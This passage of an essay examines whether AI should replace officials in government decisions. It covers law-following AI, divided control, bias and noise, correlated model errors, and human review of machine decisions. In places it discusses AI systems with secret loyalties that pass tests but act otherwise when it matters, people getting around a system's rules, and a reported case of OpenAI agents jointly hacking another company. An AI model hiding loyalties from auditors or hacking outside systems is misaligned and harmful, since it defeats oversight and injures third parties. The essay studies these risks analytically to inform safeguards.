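The US Supreme Court has made this objection on constitutional grounds, saying that only the president and vice-president are elected by the entire nation and that the president must therefore oversee how the government carries out the law. Rozenshtein points out that, by this reasoning, an AI that could copy a president's preferences and apply them to millions of decisions would seem to be the height of democratic accountability. He rejects that conclusion and suggests that professional independence and expert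 dissent may be what protects Americans from tyranny.

That reply does little for the carers, but there is a better one for officials who refuse illegal orders. Voters give a president only the powers that the law attaches to the office, and they also elect the legislature that writes the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) rests its case on this principle. An official who refuses to cut off an opposition town upholds what earlier legislatures decided. She also protects the next election, since voters cannot easily remove a government that punishes them for voting against it.

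The reply does not justify officials who sabotage lawful policies they dislike, and resistance does not always serve liberty. For decades, local registrars in the American South kept Black citizens off the electoral roll in defiance of the Constitution, using the same freedom to ignore a distant authority that other officials have used to resist abuses. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter accept that reasonable people disagree about how much friction is useful, and leave open when it is essential to liberty. The case for officials who refuse illegal orders and report them is much stronger than the case for those who are merely slow.

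### Machines that refuse illegal orders

If illegal orders are the main concern, developers might build machines that refuse them. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish such systems from "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm their principal (the person or body they work for) more than it helped. A law-following AI would also be loyal to its principal, but it would refuse illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out legal ones. It would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this idea the proposal's central innovation.

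O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison. A prisoner insults a guard, and the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine he needs to keep his sight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant law applies only to a "person" and the state itself may be immune. Since a lawsuit could not deter the AI warden, its designers would have to prevent the act in advance.

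A law-following machine could be a stronger restraint than human staff. At Józefów most of the men obeyed, whereas every copy of such a machine might refuse. The same uniformity would be dangerous if someone found a way around the machine's rules, because every copy would then comply.

To take the place of staff who refuse orders, an AI system would first have to know what was really happening. Forethought warns that AI systems tend to have less context than people and are easier to fool. A minister could tell benefits software that everyone in an opposition town had moved away, but staff with relatives there would know this was false.

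A law-following AI system would also need an interpretation of the law that the ruler did not control. A president's own lawyers can write an opinion declaring an order legal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that participants asked whether a system should follow the text of a law or its purpose, and how strictly it should obey. Perfect obedience might be undesirable, for example when a driver reaches a stop sign at an empty junction. A system that predicted how independent courts would rule might be harder to manipulate, but only while the courts remained independent.

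Outsiders would need a way to confirm that the system followed the law and that nobody had altered it since the last test. Developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will reliably do what even well-meaning principals intend. Secret loyalties would be even harder to rule out, because a system could behave well in every test and act on its loyalty only when it mattered. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to have access to a model's internal workings, training data and training code.

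Richardson's refusal was also effective partly because it was public. If software refused silently, the minister could switch it off and use another system without anyone outside knowing. A law-following machine would need to alert a court or a legislative committee through a channel the minister could not block. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government AI could report to Congress automatically in some cases, but nobody has yet shown how to do this without exposing legitimate secrets or producing too many false alarms.

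Even a machine that followed the law perfectly would not replace conscience, because a government that controls the legislature can make cruelty legal, and the machine would then carry it out. Developers could also give the machine moral values, but O'Keefe and colleagues object that these would often be the values of a private company, and that laws passed by elected legislators have a better claim to override what a user wants. This objection is reasonable in a working democracy but much weaker in a country that is no longer one.

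### Dividing control

Another approach is to prevent any one person from controlling enough machines to do great harm. Forethought suggests that armies buy AI from several independent developers and require several people to approve large operations. It also suggests that courts might be able to veto unlawful orders. A benefits agency could similarly require its director, an independent auditor and a judge to approve any order that stops payments to a whole town.

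Dividing control of the machines among several parties could replace some of the protection that comes from needing many people, but only if the parties are independent. Three suppliers provide little security if they all build on the same underlying model, and three approvers provide little if the minister appoints them and can dismiss them. Each share must also be too small for its holder to seize power alone. Forethought notes that plotters have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening, so splitting an army's machines between three commanders might leave each with enough for a coup.

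Dividing control also makes government slower, even when it is doing something useful. An agency could limit the delay by requiring several approvals only for unusual or sweeping orders, while its software still decided individual claims alone. Someone might avoid the rule by breaking a large order into thousands of small ones, so an auditor would need to look for patterns across decisions.

### Keeping people where refusal matters

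Governments could instead keep humans in posts where they can stop an abuse. One of Forethought's more tentative suggestions is that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a domestic uprising. Another is that junior officers should each command a small group of machines, so that a general who wanted to use all of them would need many people to cooperate, as generals do now.

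A broader ban on government AI would keep more people in a position to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on such a ban but are sceptical. The ban would deny citizens better services, and officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise other AI systems they cannot evaluate on their own. Governments might also abandon it if they feared falling behind foreign rivals, much as competition may push firms to automate.

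To act as a restraint, officials need the evidence, time and authority that any reviewer needs, but they must also be hard for their leaders to replace or bypass. They need some protection if they refuse an order, and a way to tell others about it. A caseworker who approves routine renewals provides little restraint, because the minister can give her files to someone else. The few officials who can stop payments to an entire town provide more, provided that the software cannot carry out the order without them.

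## Are machine decisions less idiosyncratic than human ones?

The argument for dropping safeguards and people depends on the testable claim that a capable machine decides less idiosyncratically than an official. Consistency alone does not establish this, since a machine can be consistently wrong.

### Bias, noise and what cancels out

In his interview with Nesterak, Kahneman gave the formula that connects the two kinds of error:

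mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error of a set of decisions is the average of their squared errors, where an error is the difference between a decision and the correct answer. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which is roughly how far a typical error lies from that average.

Suppose a benefits office sets weekly payments whose correct amounts are known. Its officials pay $5 too much on average, with noise of $20, so their mean squared error is 25 + 400 = 425. Its new software pays everyone exactly $10 too much, so its mean squared error is 100 + 0 = 100. A claimant who wants the right amount is better off with the software, which will overpay her by $10, while an official could easily pay her $15 too little or $25 too much.

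The treasury would prefer the officials. Over 10,000 claims, their high and low payments largely cancel out, leaving an overspend of about $50,000 a week. The software's errors are all in the same direction and cost $100,000. The squared error of the average payment across n claims is 25 + 400/n for the officials and 100 for the software, whatever the value of n, so the officials do better when n is six or more.

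It helps a budget when errors cancel out, but not the people whose cases were decided wrongly. Granting asylum to someone who doesn't qualify does nothing for a refugee whom another officer refused. The case-by-case figure therefore matters most in decisions about individuals, and in this example the machine does better on it. However, a steady error keeps affecting the same people. If software undervalues rent, tenants lose money in every office and every year, and applying again won't help them.

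The example also gives the machine no noise at all, which is generous.

### The same question asked twice

Language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero a model should give nearly the same answer every time. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with 500 hard questions drawn from real court cases. Each question set out the facts and both sides' arguments, then asked which side should win. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each sometimes changed their answer when given exactly the same text again.

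Those models are now old, but newer ones also vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied the split between bias and noise to models that reason at length before answering, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. They generally ran each task at least 30 times and calculated the share of the error that came from inconsistency. In the benefits example, that share would be 94% for the officials (400/425) and zero for the software.

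The share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on a single question, runs with unusually long reasoning were more erratic than short ones, though about as accurate. In one family of models, errors on easy questions became more consistent as the models got larger, while errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent, though this second trend was noisy.

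Noise can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the amount of noise falls. If bias² falls from 60 to 10 and noise² falls from 40 to 20, noise rises from 40% of the error to 67%. The pattern still matters to an agency, because tests on simple renewals could make software look more consistent than it would be on difficult claims.

This kind of noise is cheap to reduce. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several runs of a model made its errors less erratic. If 25 runs vary independently, averaging them reduces the noise from $20 to $4. An agency could do the same with officials, but it would have to pay 25 of them to read each file.

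### Wording and sympathy

Two claimants with the same circumstances will describe them differently. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measured how often informal fillers or other surface noise changed models' verdicts on a text when its substance stayed the same. With only one kind of noise at a realistic intensity, the GPT model changed its verdict about 2% of the time, while a Llama model did so about 12% of the time when the text became colloquial. Newer and larger models tended to be more stable.

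If the 2% figure carried over to an agency with 100,000 claims a year, the outcomes of about 2,000 claims would depend on writing style. That would be noise if the outcomes changed in both directions at random. But some of the wording in the test came from regional varieties of English, and if such wording usually counted against claimants, the agency would be biased against people who use it.

Earlier research found that models can also favour an answer because of its position, so Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) kept the order of documents fixed in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) systematically reworded questions about 138 insurance scenarios, found the models' answers unstable, and urged caution about using models to decide what a legal text means.

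Models seem better at ignoring an applicant's emotional story. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested eight models on five immigration rules, such as a requirement to file for asylum within 365 days. Adding emotional narratives changed the outcomes by 0.8% on average, and six of the eight models gave the same outcomes as before. No model changed its outcomes on the asylum deadline, even though that rule was paired with the most distressing stories. However, these rules all contained a number, so a simple form could also have enforced them. The experiment provides little evidence about cases in which the law requires an official to exercise judgement.

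In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal over war crimes. The versions varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent but not on the portrayal.

The human judges were more easily swayed than the AI by things the law treats as irrelevant, according to a Washington Post piece reproduced in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. The piece adds that this might show either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. Being swayed in this way isn't quite the same as being idiosyncratic, because if sympathy moved every judge equally, a defendant's chances would not depend on which judge he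 got.

### People and machines on the same files

A fair comparison gives people and machines the same material. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination held in early 2026. Each grader had the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's essay.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for three leading models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro).

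Nearly all of the gap came from three answers. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the regulation did not specify how to grade that. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without the three answers, agreement was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the models, so the examiners were about as consistent as the models where the rule was clear.

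Where the rule gave no guidance, 22 of the 26 models scored in or near the more generous range, and none consistently took the strict examiner's view. A candidate would be glad that her mark no longer depended on who graded her. But the strict examiner may have been right, and the examiners' disagreement exposed the gap in the regulation. An examination board that used only models would have seen them largely agree, and might never have noticed that it needed to decide how to fill that gap.

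The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in agreement ran from 0.03 to 0.76, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) also concludes that "reliability is not validity", meaning that consistent assessments aren't necessarily correct. In the study, three people and three recent models assessed legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with one another on which of three setups produced the best reasoning, and so did the people. But the models' detailed scores matched the human ones only weakly. GPT-5.5 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.33, where 1 would mean an identical order.

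*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal article, uses data collected by a researcher named Choi to compare models with individual people. A typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away and Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9. An agency that replaced a randomly chosen person with either model would have been about as close to the average human answer.

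Small models can do much worse. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had two of them rank homeless people by vulnerability. The correlation between runs ranged from near zero to moderate, and the rankings poorly predicted whom caseworkers had helped. Today's leading models are far more capable, but the result is a reason to test a system on the specific task before calling it consistent.

Good models apply clear rules very consistently, probably with less variation than the asylum officers and underwriters whose decisions differed so widely. On hard questions their answers still vary, and when they agree, they may be making the same mistake.

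### Errors in common

Correlated error is the tendency of several decision-makers, or copies of one model, to be wrong on the same cases. Copies are the extreme example, because their decisions differ only through chance or differences in their inputs.

The worry that a shared algorithm could harm a whole market goes back to Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They showed that employers who all adopt the same algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. They borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that grows only one variety of a crop.

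In a hypothetical case, an algorithm overlooks an excellent applicant 20% of the time, and a human recruiter overlooks her 25% of the time. Each of two firms would do better with the algorithm. But if both use it, she gets no offer 20% of the time, whereas two recruiters who err independently would both miss her only about 6% of the time (0.25²).

Having firms buy their software from different developers may help less than it seems. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) investigated whether systems built from shared components fail the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap in errors across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set,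 the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company overlapped more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend continues, developers will reduce the number of errors, but those that remain will be the ones most models share. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

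Some of this overlap comes from the questions. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, so even unrelated models would tend to choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing each pair's agreement with how often the remaining models pick the same wrong answer. Occasionally models are marked wrong for correct answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 problems that all 37 of its models had failed, and found that some of the agreement came from faults in the test.

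Forecasting avoids that difficulty, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. That range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

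The correlation determines how much a second or third opinion is worth. If n forecasters are equally noisy and every pair has a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the original variance:

r + (1 − r)/n

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 still have 85% of the variance of one. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 have 47%.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these people may have suited the job badly, in which case 20 perfect recruiters would also have rejected them, and the simulation cannot separate these justified rejections from shared errors.

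Economists disagree about how much harm monoculture does to a whole market. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that it can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get hired and those with offers have more choice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss of overall welfare in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk there. These results are less reassuring for public agencies, because someone refused disability benefit usually has only one agency to ask, while a rejected job applicant can look for an employer that uses different software.

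### What a second machine adds

Bureaucracies commonly guard against mistakes by requiring two approvals. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analyse such arrangements with a model in which deciders sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. How an organisation arranges its deciders affects which of these mistakes it makes. In what they call a hierarchy, a project must be approved at every level.

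Take two reviewers who each wrongly pass a bad case 20% of the time. If they err independently, a bad case gets past both only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they are identical copies of one model that give identical answers, the second always passes what the first passed, and the figure stays at 20%. For anything in between, let p be the chance that one reviewer passes the bad case and r the correlation between them. The chance that both pass it is

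p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each err in 20% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both err in 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%, of cases. The second reviewer then removes less than a third of the first reviewer's errors, compared with four-fifths if their errors were independent.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind barely helps. One way to get a correlation of 0.6 is for all the reviewers to share a single judgement in 60% of cases and decide independently in the rest. Three of them would then pass 12.3% of bad cases, and a thousand would still pass 12%. Ten fully independent reviewers would pass about one in ten million.

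A claimant who can appeal needs only one of two deciders to rule for her. Sah and Stiglitz call this a polyarchy. If each decider wrongly refuses 10% of good claims and their errors are independent, both will refuse only 1% of good claims. If the appeal goes to an identical copy of the software that made the first decision, the copy will repeat its errors, and the two together will still refuse 10% of good claims, as if there were no appeal.

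Adding more copies of one model therefore gives little protection against its errors. It reduces the random errors, which averaging would also have done, but not the errors that all the copies share. Using models to audit other models has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company.

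AI agents can also misbehave together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that a group of OpenAI's agents worked together for several days to hack another company, Hugging Face.

An agency could make its second machine more independent of the first by giving it different evidence. If the first reads a claimant's form and the second uses only payroll records, a misleading answer on the form can affect only the first. A human reviewer might be more independent still, provided she forms her own view of the case.

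### Finding and correcting a machine's quirks

Defenders of machine decisions can reply that a known, steady error is the best kind. Once the benefits office learns that its software pays everyone $10 too much, it can subtract $10 and the error falls from 100 to zero. If it learns that its officials pay $5 too much on average and tells them all to pay $5 less, their error falls only from 425 to 400.

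The agency can also look for quirks before they harm anyone, by running thousands of old or invented claims through the software and refusing to use it until it passes. Any correction then reaches every office at once.

Developers can work on instability in the same way. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method for training models to give the same information however someone phrases the question. Newer models change their verdicts at low rates, which suggests that sensitivity to wording is not permanent.

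This is a strong reply, but it works only if the agency can find the error. Noise can be seen whenever two people decide the same file differently, even if nobody knows the right answer, while bias can be seen only by comparing decisions with the right answer. Perfectly consistent software can therefore be wrong without any outward sign.

An average can also hide a bias. If the software pays tenants $10 too little and an equal number of homeowners $10 too much, its average error is zero, so subtracting that average corrects nothing. The agency will discover the problem only if it compares the two groups. Errors in rare cases are even harder to find, since a test set may contain no such cases.

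People will also look for quirks they can exploit. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that models may answer officials differently depending on their exact wording, and that officials with their own agendas may take advantage of this. Claimants could do the same. Charming one asylum officer doesn't help an applicant with the next, but wording that sways a model would work in every office until the agency noticed. Controlling how people use the model would reduce the problem, though the essay notes that local officials would lose some freedom to adapt a policy sensibly.

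### A comparison on real caseloads

Existing studies leave the central question open. The Thai experiment gave people and machines the same files, but there were only 15, and nobody could say which reading of the regulation was correct. Posner and Saran used only one imaginary appeal. The homelessness study used real decisions but small models.

Court records alone can't show whether machine decisions are less idiosyncratic than human ones. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026), a paper on American immigration courts, reviews earlier findings that asylum outcomes depend on the judge, but also on whether applicants have lawyers or dependents and how free their home countries are. Researchers have to allow for these other factors when they infer disagreement between judges from grant rates. Software could decide all of those cases again, but agreeing with the judge would not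 mean its decisions were right.

A better test would start with a few thousand closed files from a real agency, chosen at random, plus extra files from rare kinds of case. The files should come from an area where later evidence establishes the correct answer, such as benefit claims that payroll records can confirm. Several officials would decide each file separately, under their usual time limits and without seeing the original decision. The software and a system from another developer would each decide every file many times, with the documents reordered and the claimant's statement reworded. Both people and machines could request missing evidence, since good officials often do.

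The researchers could then calculate bias and noise for each decider, overall and for groups such as tenants or people who write in a second language. They would also need to record which files each decider got wrong, to see how often a second official, a second copy of the same model or a different model caught the first decider's mistakes.

If the software had a lower total error, including on the rare cases, and no group did worse than under the officials, the claim that machines are less idiosyncratic would be well supported for that kind of decision. The agency could drop safeguards that only reduce noise. If the copies kept missing the same files while officials caught many of them, the agency would still need a check that was not another copy. Asylum decisions would remain harder to assess, because usually nobody can find out whether a refused applicant was telling the truth. The same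 test could measure noise in those decisions, but it would provide much less evidence about bias.

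## Do human reviewers improve a capable machine's decisions?

An agency that wants a check other than another copy of its software will probably think of a human reviewer. Danzig thought the best argument for adding one is that the human and the machine will probably do better together than either would alone. He added that the pair is harder to subvert, much as an account is harder to break into when it requires both a password and a code sent to a phone. People often gave what he thought was a poor reason, that some decisions are too important to leave to a machine. This implies that humans make them better, which he doubted because bias, fatigue and slow thinking affect humans too, and people have caused catastrophes by rejecting a machine's correct judgement.

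Researchers have tested the claim about performance many times, but they have paid much less attention to subversion.

### When a reviewer removes more errors than she adds

A reviewer changes the outcome only when she overrides the machine. Let e be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, h the share of those errors that she corrects, and f the share of the machine's correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. The total number of errors falls only if

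e × h > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the errors she removes and the right side is the errors she adds, both as shares of all decisions.

Suppose a caseworker corrects half of the software's errors (h = 50%) and wrongly overturns one in 50 of its correct decisions (f = 2%). If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, she removes 5 percentage points of error and adds 1.8, so the error rate falls to 6.8%. The agency then upgrades to software that is wrong in only 2% of cases. If she reviews as carefully as before, she now removes 1 point and adds 1.96, so the error rate rises to 2.96%. Her reviews reduce errors only if the software's error rate is above f/(h + f), or about 3.8%.

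Better machines make the test harder to pass because they leave fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to spoil. When the software is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer helps only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. At 2% she must be more than 49 times as likely, and at 0.1% more than 999 times. The caseworker in the example is 25 times as likely, so she would pass at 10% but not at the two lower error rates.

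An upgrade may also change how she behaves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower h. If she learns that the software is usually right, she may interfere less, which would lower f but probably also h.

An error count treats all errors as equally serious, but sometimes one kind does more harm than another. Suppose caseworkers review only refusals, and 200 out of 10,000 refusals are wrong. They correct 100 of these and mistakenly overturn 196 correct refusals. If a wrongful refusal costs a family $20,000 because they lose their home, while paying someone who doesn't qualify costs $1,000, the reviews prevent $2 million of harm and cause $196,000. At $10 a file, the reviews cost $100,000. The agency should keep the reviews, even though they increase the number of errors from 200 to 296.

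### Managers and judges who overruled algorithms

The early evidence on people overriding algorithms comes from simple scoring systems that predate language models capable of deciding cases. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they preferred.

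The firms' main difficulty was keeping workers, who typically left after about 99 days despite several weeks of paid training. Workers hired after a location introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

The researchers then compared 445 managers by how often they made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while passing over a green one. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they had noticed something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Green applicants who were passed over for a red one but hired in a later month stayed roughly 14% longer than the red applicants chosen ahead of them. At the firms that measured output, exceptions did not bring in noticeably more productive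 workers.

Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, and the work was simple. Someone choosing a colleague for a complicated job might learn more from an interview than these managers did.

Judges' overrides are harder to assess because when a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw risk scores from a points system and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases.

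Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone whose score fell in a given range, and their results helped the researchers estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. The researchers then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so a lenient judge didn't look worse simply because she released more people.

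On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The court could not reliably limit overrides to the best judges, because even with this many cases, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show who the best ones were. An agency with fewer cases would find this even harder.

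Closer public scrutiny doesn't seem to make judges use the advice better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

### When two opinions are worse than one

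Agencies might expect highly trained reviewers to do better than hiring managers. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing their diagnoses with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

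The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Confident predictions improved it, but uncertain ones reduced it. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, also improved the radiologists' accuracy. They therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

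The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist starts by thinking that a disease is as likely to be present as absent, and a shadow on the image raises the odds to three to one, or a 75% chance of disease. The AI reports the same odds. If its evidence were independent of hers, the combined odds would be nine to one, or a 90% chance. But if the AI is responding only to the same shadow, the chance is still 75%.

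The AI in this experiment dates from 2019, so the results are weak evidence of how well current systems read X-rays. The mistakes in combining evidence could occur with any machine.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the most comprehensive summary of the older research. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

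Overall, the combination of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In each of two tasks, an AI alone was right 73% of the time. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To bring the AI's 27% error rate down to 10%, they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

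If that is right, Danzig's argument holds best where machines are still the weaker partner. It gets weaker as they overtake people.

Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The type of task mattered more. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options, as a caseworker does when approving or refusing a claim. They seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain was small enough to be due to chance. A caseworker might therefore be more useful helping to write the letter explaining a refusal than deciding whether to refuse.

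The results varied widely between experiments. The researchers included only tasks that people and AI could each do alone, and in more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to establish whether that works better.

### Doctors working with language models

Language models can discuss a case and answer questions about their reasoning, which might make them easier to review than a risk score. Early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written descriptions of patients to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

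A more structured arrangement worked better in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), by Selin Everett and colleagues. Seventy clinicians and a specially configured GPT model each gave a diagnosis, and the model then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, compared with 75% with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, though the difference between its score and the clinicians' was not statistically significant.

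The older pattern therefore largely held in these experiments. The AI helped the doctors, but there was no sign that the doctors helped the AI. But written cases favour the AI, because someone has already examined the patient and decided what to write down. At a bedside, a doctor might notice that a patient who says he feels fine is short of breath.

These models are from the GPT-4 generation, and the leading systems of 2026 are far more capable, so the experiments don't show how many of a newer model's errors a doctor would catch. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, so a reviewer would have to be better to be useful. Its explanations might also be clearer, which could make the remaining errors easier to find or make wrong answers more convincing.

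### How reviewers lose attention and skill

Automation bias lowers h, because a reviewer who accepts whatever the machine proposes cannot correct its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors given sound advice, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Real systems are rarely wrong half the time, but a reviewer who sees fewer errors may be less suspicious of each one.

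Reviewers may also come to rely more on the machine. Nicolas Spatola summarises his experiments on this in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026). People relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it helped them think through the problem. Those given direct answers were also worse at noticing the AI's later errors, even obvious ones. An agency that measured only how quickly its caseworkers cleared files would see an improvement while they became less useful as reviewers.

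Reviewers who check less thoroughly are not always careless. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes and catches half of the errors. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, a caseworker catches one error for about every 6.7 hours of checking. If it is wrong in 1%, she needs about 67 hours. A caseworker with a daily target would sensibly spend less time on each file, and her manager would probably approve.

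A recommendation can also change what a reviewer risks by disagreeing. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so the judges had not simply learned something new about the defendant. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed what judges risked by making certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release goes badly.

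The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then ask the operator to watch the automation and take over if it fails. But people cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they no longer practise, and an operator has to take over in unusual conditions, when she needs those skills most. Bainbridge also noted that when a computer has the job because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator still has to judge whether those decisions are acceptable, though she may not be able to work out the right answer herself.

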